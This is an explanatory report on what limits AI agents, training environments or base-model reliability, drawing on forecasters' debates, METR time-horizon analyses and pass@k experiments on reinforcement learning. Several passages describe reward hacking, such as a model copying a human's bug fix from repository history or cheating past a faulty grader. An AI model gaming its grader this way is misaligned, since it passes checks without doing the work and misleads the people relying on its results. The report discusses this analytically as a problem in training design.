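# Training environments or base-model reliability: what limits AI agents in the next few years, and how to forecast with both

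## The disagreement and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through a website, then uses the result to choose its next step. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train agents in two main stages. The model first learns from a very large body of text, then practises on tasks in simulated settings called training environments.

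Forecasters disagree about which round of training currently limits agents. Some say laboratories lack good environments. Others say the model still makes too many small errors when it starts training in those environments, and that only a bigger or better first round will fix this. Forecast dates depend on the answer, because laboratories can add environments every month, which suggests steady gains, while a much larger model has to wait for the data centres that can train and run it, which suggests jumps.

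### How a developer makes an agent

In the first round, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text and other data. *How did large language models get that way*, an online explainer, describes this as "here is a gigantic pile of text, learn to predict whatever comes next". Pretraining is useful because the network has to learn general concepts to predict well, and those concepts carry over to other uses. The network at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

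A base model continues text, which isn't enough to do a job. The next round of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. "Verifiable" means that the result can be checked dependably, for example against a known answer to a mathematics problem. The wave of RLVR training began with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment startups for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI.

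Most of the vocabulary also comes from their account. An environment is the setting in which the agent acts, including the actions it can take and their effects. A task is one objective inside an environment, together with its grader. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

Fixing a software bug shows how the parts fit together. An engineer takes a git repository, which contains a project's files and the history of changes to them, and freezes it at a point when some tests fail. The prompt is a description of the bug and a request to fix it. The environment is usually an isolated virtual computer with the files, an operating system and the tools to read, edit and run code. The model issues a command, the environment returns the output, and the model issues another. It might search for the faulty function, reproduce the error, change four lines, run the tests, find that something else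 has broken, and try again.

When the model stops, the grader runs the tests. It checks that the tests that used to fail now pass and that the ones that used to pass still do, so the model doesn't get credit for fixing one function by breaking another. Say the score is 1 if all these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The training software then updates the model's weights. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same task many times and compares the rollouts. Suppose 4 of 64 rollouts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is about 0.06, so each success is 0.94 above the average and each failure is 0.06 below it. The software makes the tokens of the successful rollouts more likely, in proportion to that 0.94, and the tokens of the failures slightly less likely. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size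 of the update but not its direction.) If all 64 rollouts fail, or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that is too hard to teach one base model anything can still be excellent for training a stronger one.

The procedure is crude in two ways. In its plain form it gives equal credit to every token in a rollout, so a model that blundered for an hour and then recovered gets some reinforcement for the blunders. It also reinforces whatever scores well, even if that isn't what the engineer intended. If the repository still contains its later history, the model can find a human's fix for the bug, copy it and pass. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was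 meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment.

After training, the developer or a customer connects the model to real tools through a program called the scaffold, which sends the model's commands to a real computer and returns the results. The loop is the same as in training, except that the model has never practised on this repository and no grader scores the result. Reliability matters here, meaning how consistently the model gets steps and whole tasks right, as distinct from whether it can ever do so. The model that succeeded in 4 of 64 attempts can fix the bug, but it is too unreliable for anyone to use.

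Some of these terms are imprecise, which makes counts of environments hard to compare. A coding environment often holds a single task, while one imitation of Excel may support hundreds, so a company with a thousand environments may have less practice material than a company with fifty. The rounds of training are also hard to separate. Laboratories collect successful rollouts and train the model to imitate them, sometimes in a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning called midtraining, so work on environments can improve the model before its reinforcement learning starts. An outsider who sees a better agent cannot easily tell which round improved it, and the laboratories publish little that would help.

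### The exchange of 2025

The question took its current form in mid-2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters argue. The discussion began with *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between two of the forum's writers, Tsvi and Abram. Tsvi argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability, was not extremely likely to arrive within ten years.

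A reader who shared these doubts thought that Tsvi had passed over the best evidence, which was that language models were bad at getting things done. Claude, Anthropic's model, could not run a vending-machine business without terrible decisions. No model, as far as the reader knew, had finished the children's game Pokémon unless people adjusted its scaffold along the way, and Claude 4 had hardly improved on Claude 3 at it. (These were the models of early and mid-2025.)

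Another participant drew the opposite lesson from the same cases, arguing that the models' performance was impressive because they had never trained on anything like Pokémon or a vending machine. The labs would presumably add such tasks to their reinforcement learning soon. The doubter replied that people had talked about language-model agents for years and the labs had surely been trying to build them, so if the idea worked, the results would be visible by now. The doubter added that these were supposed to be general agents, and that the fair test of a general agent is a task it has not trained on.

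As reasoning this is perfectly respectable. When able people try a method for years and it keeps failing, the failures count against the method. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum about AI hardware and training, went after the premise about years. Reinforcement learning for models that use tools had worked only since late 2024, he replied, and OpenAI's o3 was the first proper prototype. Earlier attempts at agents had used other methods, and their failure told little about this one. He then named what the new method still lacked:

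- A further scale-up of pretraining. The agents of the time were rickety and failed in odd ways, and Nesov expected that a larger base model would bring enough "redundant reliability" for some of the noise to fall away. Redundancy here means having several partly independent ways to reach or check a right answer, so that one failure does not sink the task.
- Environments. Laboratories had only begun that year to build them in earnest for agents that use tools.
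- Hardware. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips, made RLVR on large models significantly more efficient, and data centres were only starting to switch it on in quantity.

Nesov put the first two items in the same reply, and they complement each other, though later arguments often treat them as rival theories. The new racks make it affordable to run reinforcement learning on a larger base model, a larger base model makes fewer mistakes in each rollout, and environments give it something to practise on. Nesov did not rank the items, and he declined to say how likely the method was to succeed. He expected the models of 2026 to give the first fair chance to judge it.

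Nobody in the conversation had much inside knowledge. The doubter admitted not knowing what tasks the models trained on. Another participant relied on a dinner conversation with an employee, apparently of Google DeepMind, whose team was training models on games. Nesov was also an outsider and used public releases to estimate when the method began to work.

The competing explanations for why an agent fails should have different observable consequences. If it fails because it lacks practice, adding training environments in one field should improve its performance there even with the same base model, and fields without new environments should gain less. If it fails because of noise, it will be able to do each step but will make mistakes at different points on each attempt. A better base model should then improve performance across many fields, including those with no training environments. A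 laboratory may change both the environments and the base model between releases, which makes it harder to tell which caused an improvement.

### Four positions

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". They argue that a lab that adds compute to reinforcement learning without varied, good-quality tasks risks wasting much of that compute. They cite Kevin Lu, who has argued that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. A piece in IEEE Spectrum makes the milder claim that the next leap "won't come from bigger models alone", which most people who believe in bigger models could also accept.

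The clearest statement of the view that the base model is the limit is the first item on Nesov's list, though his other two items show that he does not consider it the only limit. Some forecasters go further than Nesov. They regard the growth of RLVR between 2025 and 2027 as a one-time boost and expect pretraining to drive most near-term progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks both sides expect too much from the input they favour. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), he agrees that better environments will drive a substantial part of progress, but says that such improvements are "already priced into the existing trend". He argues that a long, fairly straight line of progress is the combined result of many separate advances, in pretraining as much as in environments.

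In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points to another limit, which is that models lack continual learning, the ability to pick up a job while doing it, as a new employee does. He sees the trade in training environments as a sign of this, since laboratories would not need to train a model on every program in advance if it could learn them on the job.

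These positions address slightly different questions, which is part of why the disagreement persists. Barber and Denain describe what laboratories find hard to get. Greenblatt could accept their whole description and still forecast no acceleration. Patel asks what would be enough to automate a whole job, and his objection could still hold even if laboratories had no shortage of environments.

### What counts as a bottleneck

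To compare the positions, this report defines the "bottleneck" as the input whose increase would now raise capability most. An input can be essential without being the bottleneck.

Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about this in August 2026, in Dwarkesh's podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel suspected that data from human experts, much of it in the form of environments, underlay most of the recent progress. Greenblatt objected that laboratories spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is, by his estimate, only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a good reply to anyone who infers from a small budget that data does not matter, but it does not show that more data is what laboratories now need most. Greenblatt had already made a claim about data's marginal value, saying that removing the last two doublings of data from human experts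 would not make a huge difference.

He also took environments seriously. He thought they had improved since 2024 mainly because laboratories had learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems now do much of the building. The term "environments" therefore covers several inputs (expert hours, design knowledge and automated labour), and a person can think one is scarce and another plentiful.

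The definition also needs a unit for comparing increases in each input, such as a doubling or a dollar of spending. Capability can be measured by the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the stock of good environments lengthened the time horizon by 20%, and doubling pretraining compute lengthened it by 30%. Pretraining would then be the bottleneck per doubling. But if doubling the environments cost a tenth as much as doubling the compute, environments would be the bottleneck per dollar, by a wide margin. Two forecasters could therefore agree on all of these figures and still disagree about what limits agents. For a forecast, the most useful unit is probably the increase that laboratories can achieve in the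 forecast period, because a cheap input that nobody can expand quickly will not help agents reach a given capability sooner.

The answer varies by domain. Sampath, a commenter on LessWrong, sorts tasks by whether they are bounded, like a contest problem, or unbounded, like a financial analysis in Excel, and by whether the laboratory has the relevant experts in house. Programming contests are bounded and laboratories employ many programmers, and a preview of o3 already excelled at these contests in December 2024. Coding in messy real projects is unbounded, but the laboratories still have the expertise, and Sampath puts products such as OpenAI's Codex second. Office work for which the laboratory must first hire finance professionals comes last. The scarcest input is probably not the same in all of these domains. A mathematics problem with a known answer may need no environment, so a shortage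 of environments can hardly be what limits a model there, whereas in financial work somebody has to build a replica of the software and find an expert who can define a good answer.

The limiting factor can also change within a year, partly because laboratories move money and staff toward whatever seems scarcest, and if they succeed, something else becomes the scarcest. A new generation of chips can also make a larger base model practical over a few quarters. OpenAI may already have gone through one such change. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an outside account, reports that the company drew 18 months of gains from reinforcement learning on a single base model and then fixed the problems in its pretraining. If that is right, a forecaster who studied OpenAI during those months would have had good reason to name reinforcement learning as the source of progress, but would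 have needed to reconsider as soon as a new base model was ready.

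## How small error rates limit long tasks and what training can teach

Nesov expected a larger base model to help agents mainly by making them err less often. Even a small error rate per step can make an agent fail most long tasks, because it has to get every step right. These errors also limit what training can teach, since a model that almost never completes a task learns almost nothing from attempting it.

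### Errors that multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which success falls to one half. Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. At p = 0.99 the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 22. At p = 0.999 they are 693 and 223 steps. For small error rates the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that errs a tenth as often can handle tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, its score would rise only from 99% to 99.9%. This is the best reason to think that a modest-looking improvement in the base model could produce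 a large jump in what agents can do.

The model's assumptions are strong. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a programmer who breaks something often finds out when the tests fail and then fixes it. The model also applies only to work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because one wrong answer doesn't affect the other 999. Debugging a complex system fits the model much better, because each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense in light of the earlier ones.

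### Ord's half-life

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Nobody can count the steps in such tasks consistently, so Ord measured task length in minutes of human work instead. He proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate.

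If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. That length is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

The hypothesis has only one adjustable number per agent, so an agent's 50% horizon determines its horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated at the time that horizons doubled every seven months. On that trend, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

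Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, which have two adjustable numbers each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had estimated horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He said that nobody had yet done the formal statistical comparison.

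Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. But Ord pointed out that the human curve also combined people of different ability, which makes it decline more slowly than any one person's curve would.

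Hamilton (2026) did a fuller comparison using the Weibull distribution, a formula from survival analysis that adds a shape parameter to Ord's model. The hazard is constant if this parameter is 1, falls as the task goes on if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best of them, and about 0.37 for people. He read this as good news because it suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task.

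In February 2026, Ord withdrew his claim that agents have a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He may have conceded too much, because the fitted curves look the same whether agents become more reliable as they work or tasks differ in difficulty. A footnote in his earlier paper had raised the second possibility.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, showed the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

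Neither figure is precise. In a note on the limits of the measure, a researcher at METR (2026) said they had no idea whether the model's true 50% horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Even at 3.5 hours, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 68 minutes.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce such a gap even if the agent's reliability doesn't change as it works. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within each task, but 60% of tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

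- At 27 minutes it completes 98% of the easy tasks and 54% of the hard ones, or 80% overall.
- At 4 hours 49 minutes it completes 83% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 50% overall.

These are Opus 4.5's two horizons. The hard tasks pull overall success below 80% at short task lengths. At greater lengths, the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so overall success falls only as fast as success on the easy ones. In the combined curve, the agent's hazard therefore appears to decline with time, although it never declines on any individual task.

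Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this holds generally for METR's type of curve. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards gives exactly the same curve, and tasks with rising hazards can give it too. Hamilton's fit therefore cannot establish that agents become steadier. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, but this part follows quickly from standard results in survival analysis.

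Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the hazard on a task is constant, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a similar two-hour task, since both require two hours of work without failure. Zhao used this to test METR's records of individual runs and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For five leading models in the older data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human completion times, and in both datasets it depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. A rising estimate could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for the agent increases faster than the time a person needs to complete them.

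Other features of METR's method also flatten the curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β measures how steeply success falls with task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio implies a β of about 1 and Opus 4.5's a β of about 0.6. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure can account for those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as passed by the later Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the estimated human times also lower the 80% horizon, perhaps by a fifth. A modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also lowered 80% horizons across all models.

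Researchers therefore disagree about how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the spread in difficulty explicitly and concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he got 0.8 minutes where METR had 15. People who work with METR replied that its simpler curve already accounts for most of the spread, because METR fits it to all the tasks of a given length together. One of them had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimates of human time for real differences in difficulty. Moss withdrew part of his description of METR's method. The size of the effect on the horizon remained unresolved, but the replies did not dispute that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

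A task's length in human time is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 newer tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This plateau conflicts with the assumption in Ord's model that human minutes are interchangeable steps.

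The choice of formula matters most to forecasters at high reliability. From Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's formula, with the slope that fits the model's two published figures, gives about seven seconds. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve can give a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve, and that the data do not favour either. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A forecast of when dependable agents will arrive therefore depends mostly on the choice of formula if it is extrapolated from the 50% trend.

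### Slips and missing skills

A model can have an average error rate of 1% for two different reasons. It may fail at random on one step in a hundred, whatever the step is. Or it may handle 99 kinds of step perfectly and always fail the hundredth because it never learned how a certain tool works. If tasks draw their steps at random, the success rate falls with task length in the same way in both cases. But one suitable training environment might teach the missing skill, while it would not fix the random errors.

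Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third, and its results varied on the rest. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

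So a good part of what looks like unreliability is a stable difference between tasks. This suggests that many failures come from missing skills rather than random slips, and to that extent it supports the view that training environments are the limit. But METR usually makes six attempts per task, and a model with a 5% chance of success would fail all six nearly three quarters of the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" failed may be long chains of steps on which it slips somewhere in nearly every attempt. A larger base model may also start with more of the missing skills.

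### What redundancy can add

In the simple model, one error ruins the task. Redundancy can prevent this, either by taking a vote across several attempts or by catching mistakes before they do harm.

Majority voting can make a model more reliable. If a model that is right 90% of the time makes three independent attempts at a question, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority answer is right 97.2% of the time. In a long task with a 1% error rate per step, three independent votes on every step would cut that rate to about 0.03%. This would lengthen the 50% horizon from 69 steps to over 2,300, but each step would take three times as many attempts.

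If the three attempts always fail together, voting gains nothing and the model stays at 90%. Real agents' attempts fail together more often than they would if they were independent. A model that always solves 85 tasks in a hundred, never solves 5 and solves the other 10 half the time also averages 90%. A majority vote of three leaves it at 90%, because voting doesn't help on a task the model gets right exactly half the time. When the chance of success is below half, voting lowers it, for example from 40% to 35%. Voting also requires a program to compare the answers, which is easy for numbers but hard for rewritten software.

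Checking is often more practical. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its errors before going on. Then 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. A model that erred a tenth as often and never checked its work would have the same horizon. The two effects multiply, so a model that halves both its error rate and the share of errors that escape notice can handle tasks four times as long.

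Here too, the gain depends on whether the checker can detect the errors. A model that misunderstands an instruction will usually misunderstand it again when it reviews its work. Suppose half of its errors are slips, of which it catches 90%, and half are misunderstandings, of which it catches none. The rate of uncorrected errors then falls only from 1% to 0.55%, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 126. An outside check, such as running the tests, helps more because it does not depend on the model's understanding of the instruction.

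Nesov expected a larger base model to bring "redundant reliability" but did not define the phrase, which can be read in three ways. He may have meant redundancy inside the network. A larger model has learned more facts and more ways of solving problems, so when one line of reasoning fails, another still leads to the right answer, and the error rate per step drops. He may have meant that the agent notices and recovers from its mistakes over a whole task. Or he may have used "redundant" to mean more than enough, since a model with ability to spare will still complete a task when something unexpected happens. This last reading fits the rest of his reply, in which he wanted to see what the training method could do once early technical problems no longer obscured it.

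The readings lead to different forecasts. A lower error rate per step would most naturally come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach recovery directly, because it rewards finishing the task even if the agent made mistakes and fixed them along the way. If recovery is what agents lack, better environments might supply much of the reliability that Nesov expected from scale.

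In Hamilton's estimates, more capable models had a lower hazard overall, but the shape of the curve did not change with size. He concluded that larger models make fewer errors without getting better at recovering from them. This assumes that the shape of the curve measures recovery, and Zhao's argument removes the basis for that assumption, since the shape depends just as much on how tasks differ. Hamilton also used released models, which differ in training as well as size. Experiments that vary only size and count errors at each step can test his conclusion far more directly.

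### What a model can learn from its attempts

Reliability also determines what a model can learn from an environment, because GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures. A model that passes a task with probability q gets at least one success in 64 rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁴, which is 73% at a pass rate of 2% and 6% at 0.1%. At the lower pass rate, the model learns nothing from 94% of the batches, though they still use computing time.

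Combined with the compounding model, this shows how much the error rate limits training. A model that errs on 1% of steps passes a 687-step task 0.1% of the time. A better base model that errs on half as many steps passes it 3.2% of the time, and 87% of its batches contain a success. The table shows how far training can reach at three error rates, assuming independent steps and no recovery from errors.

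| Errors per step | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Longest task with a success in at least half of all batches of 64 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | about 450 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | about 900 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | about 4,500 |

A model can therefore practise usefully on tasks about six and a half times as long as those it completes half the time. Adding computing power extends that range much less than reducing errors does. Doubling the rollouts from 64 to 128 raises the limit by 15%, from about 450 steps to about 520, while halving the error rate doubles it. For long tasks, this is probably the strongest argument that base-model reliability matters more than training environments.

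If failures come from missing skills, the calculation overestimates what training can teach. An average pass rate of 2% over many tasks could mean that the model passes each task 2% of the time, or that it always passes 2% of the tasks and never passes the rest. In the second case, no batch teaches it anything. The many unanimous results in METR's data suggest that the actual pattern is somewhere between these two, and extra rollouts are wasted on the tasks the model never passes.

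Grading mistakes also matter more when success is rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 0.5% of failed attempts, perhaps because the model found a way to cheat. If the model's true pass rate is 50%, about one in 200 of the attempts that training reinforces will actually be failures. If its true pass rate is 0.1%, about five in six will be, and training will mostly teach the model to cheat. A laboratory with a weaker base model therefore needs more accurate graders to benefit from training on a hard task.

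A better base model also makes some environments too easy to learn from. Once a model passes a task 99.9% of the time, 94% of its batches of 64 attempts contain only successes, and it learns as little from the task as from one it never solves. When a laboratory finishes a stronger base model, some of its hardest environments will become useful for training, and many of its old ones will stop being useful. Its demand for new, harder environments may well rise, which is one reason a shortage of environments is weak evidence that base models do not matter.

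Environment builders can partly compensate for a weak base model by dividing long tasks. Suppose they split the 687-step task into seven stages of about 98 steps and give credit for each stage completed. A model with a 1% error rate gets through the first stage 37% of the time. In almost every batch, some attempts will get further than others, which gives the model something to learn from. Alternatively, the builders can first train the model on separate 98-step tasks. If that practice lowers its error rate to 0.5%, the full task comes within reach without any change to the base model.

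The replacement is only partial. Someone has to define the stages and write a grader for each one, and a model that earns credit for stages may learn to collect it without finishing the job. Short tasks also leave out some of what makes long ones hard, such as keeping track of a decision made 500 steps earlier. The plan also depends on practice with short tasks lowering the error rate on long ones, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it will. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, training on easier tasks will remove slips but won't teach it the skills it lacks.

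## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Training in an environment can raise a model's score by teaching it to do something new or by making it succeed more often at tasks it already solved occasionally. The difference matters for forecasts because the second kind of gain runs out. If RLVR only brings out abilities the base model gained in pretraining, better environments will help only until the model uses those abilities reliably. Further progress would then need a better base model.

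Nesov described this worry in *Slowdown After 2028*, published in spring 2025. He estimated that the compute in a frontier training system was growing about 3.5-fold a year, and that this would fall to about 1.4-fold around 2029, once companies could no longer increase their spending. If RLVR creates no new abilities, agents will also improve more slowly from then on. He cited s1 as a sign that RLVR might not create new abilities. In that work, models trained to imitate just 1,000 written-out solutions performed about as well as models trained with RLVR. A thousand examples seem too few to teach much mathematics, so the models probably had most of the ability already. But imitating good solutions can also teach new methods, so the s1 result is not conclusive.

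### The Tsinghua experiments

In the best-known test, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR. It measured pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy, while pass@k with k in the hundreds shows whether the model can find the answer at all. If RLVR teaches new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the original however many attempts both get.

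For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another group had already trained versions of these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem from each base model and its trained version. The problems came from six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They made the same comparison for models that write code and for one that reads images.

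The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Nesov read from the published curves that the crossing point, where the base model catches up, fell between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. On any one benchmark, the crossing point was nearly the same across variants of GRPO, and longer training if anything reduced the number of attempts needed to reach it.

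Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
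| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model did nearly all of its useful learning in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones, and its pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may hit on the right number by luck, so the researchers checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. Code is even less likely to succeed by luck, because it has to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed there too. The trained model also solved few problems that its starting model never solved. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding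 problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had never solved.

These results are more convincing because pass@k can reveal new abilities when training supplies them. The group showed this by testing distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k.

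Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of RLVR-trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". That fairly describes the models they tested, most of which had been trained on several thousand short problems. They said that longer training, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns, might get past this limit.

### Why the curves cross, and what training gains

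Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99%. After training, it solves 70% of the tasks with a 90% chance per attempt and never solves the other 30%, so its pass@1 is 63% and its pass@100 is 70%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 24 attempts, where its pass rate is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

Training has lowered the model's pass@100 score, but anyone using it for real work would still choose the trained model, because outside a test there is often no way to tell which of a hundred answers is right.

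The advantage grows when a job requires several tasks in a row. If a job consists of ten tasks, all from the seven in ten that the trained model can do, that model finishes the job 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The base model's chance is about one in ten trillion, so no practical number of attempts would be enough. Training made the whole job feasible without adding a new ability on any single task.

RLVR can therefore improve reliability itself, and practice on the existing base model can supply some of what Nesov expected from a larger one. In the example, however, any job that includes one of the three abandoned tasks will always fail. If jobs drew their ten tasks at random, only 3% would avoid all the abandoned ones.

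The Tsinghua models were also far below their supposed ceiling, the base model's pass@256. On new problems, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below it for all six training algorithms the group tried. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, but much of it must be room for better reinforcement learning on the same base model. The ceiling won't limit trained models until training gets much closer to it.

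### Whether RLVR has to narrow what a model can do

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the fall in pass@256 on the way laboratories usually run the training. In their set-up the model attempts each problem eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, the model's true success rate is probably near one in eight, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More practice on the problem therefore cannot raise its pass@256, and only leads the model to favour the solutions it happened to find and neglect others. Most updates in ordinary training come from such problems.

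Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have avoided that drop and given up only 0.4 percentage points of pass@1.

They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A training method built on this idea raised pass@256 from 53% to 63% on AIME 2025, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by less than half a percentage point or not at all.

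It isn't clear that these were new abilities. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some problems counted as unsolvable would be solved if the model made another 256 attempts. The training method also gives reason for doubt, because it never shows the model a correct solution. When all eight attempts fail, it can only make those wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to everything else the model might write. Chen and colleagues do establish that RLVR need not narrow a model, and that a ceiling measured at 256 attempts is probably too low.

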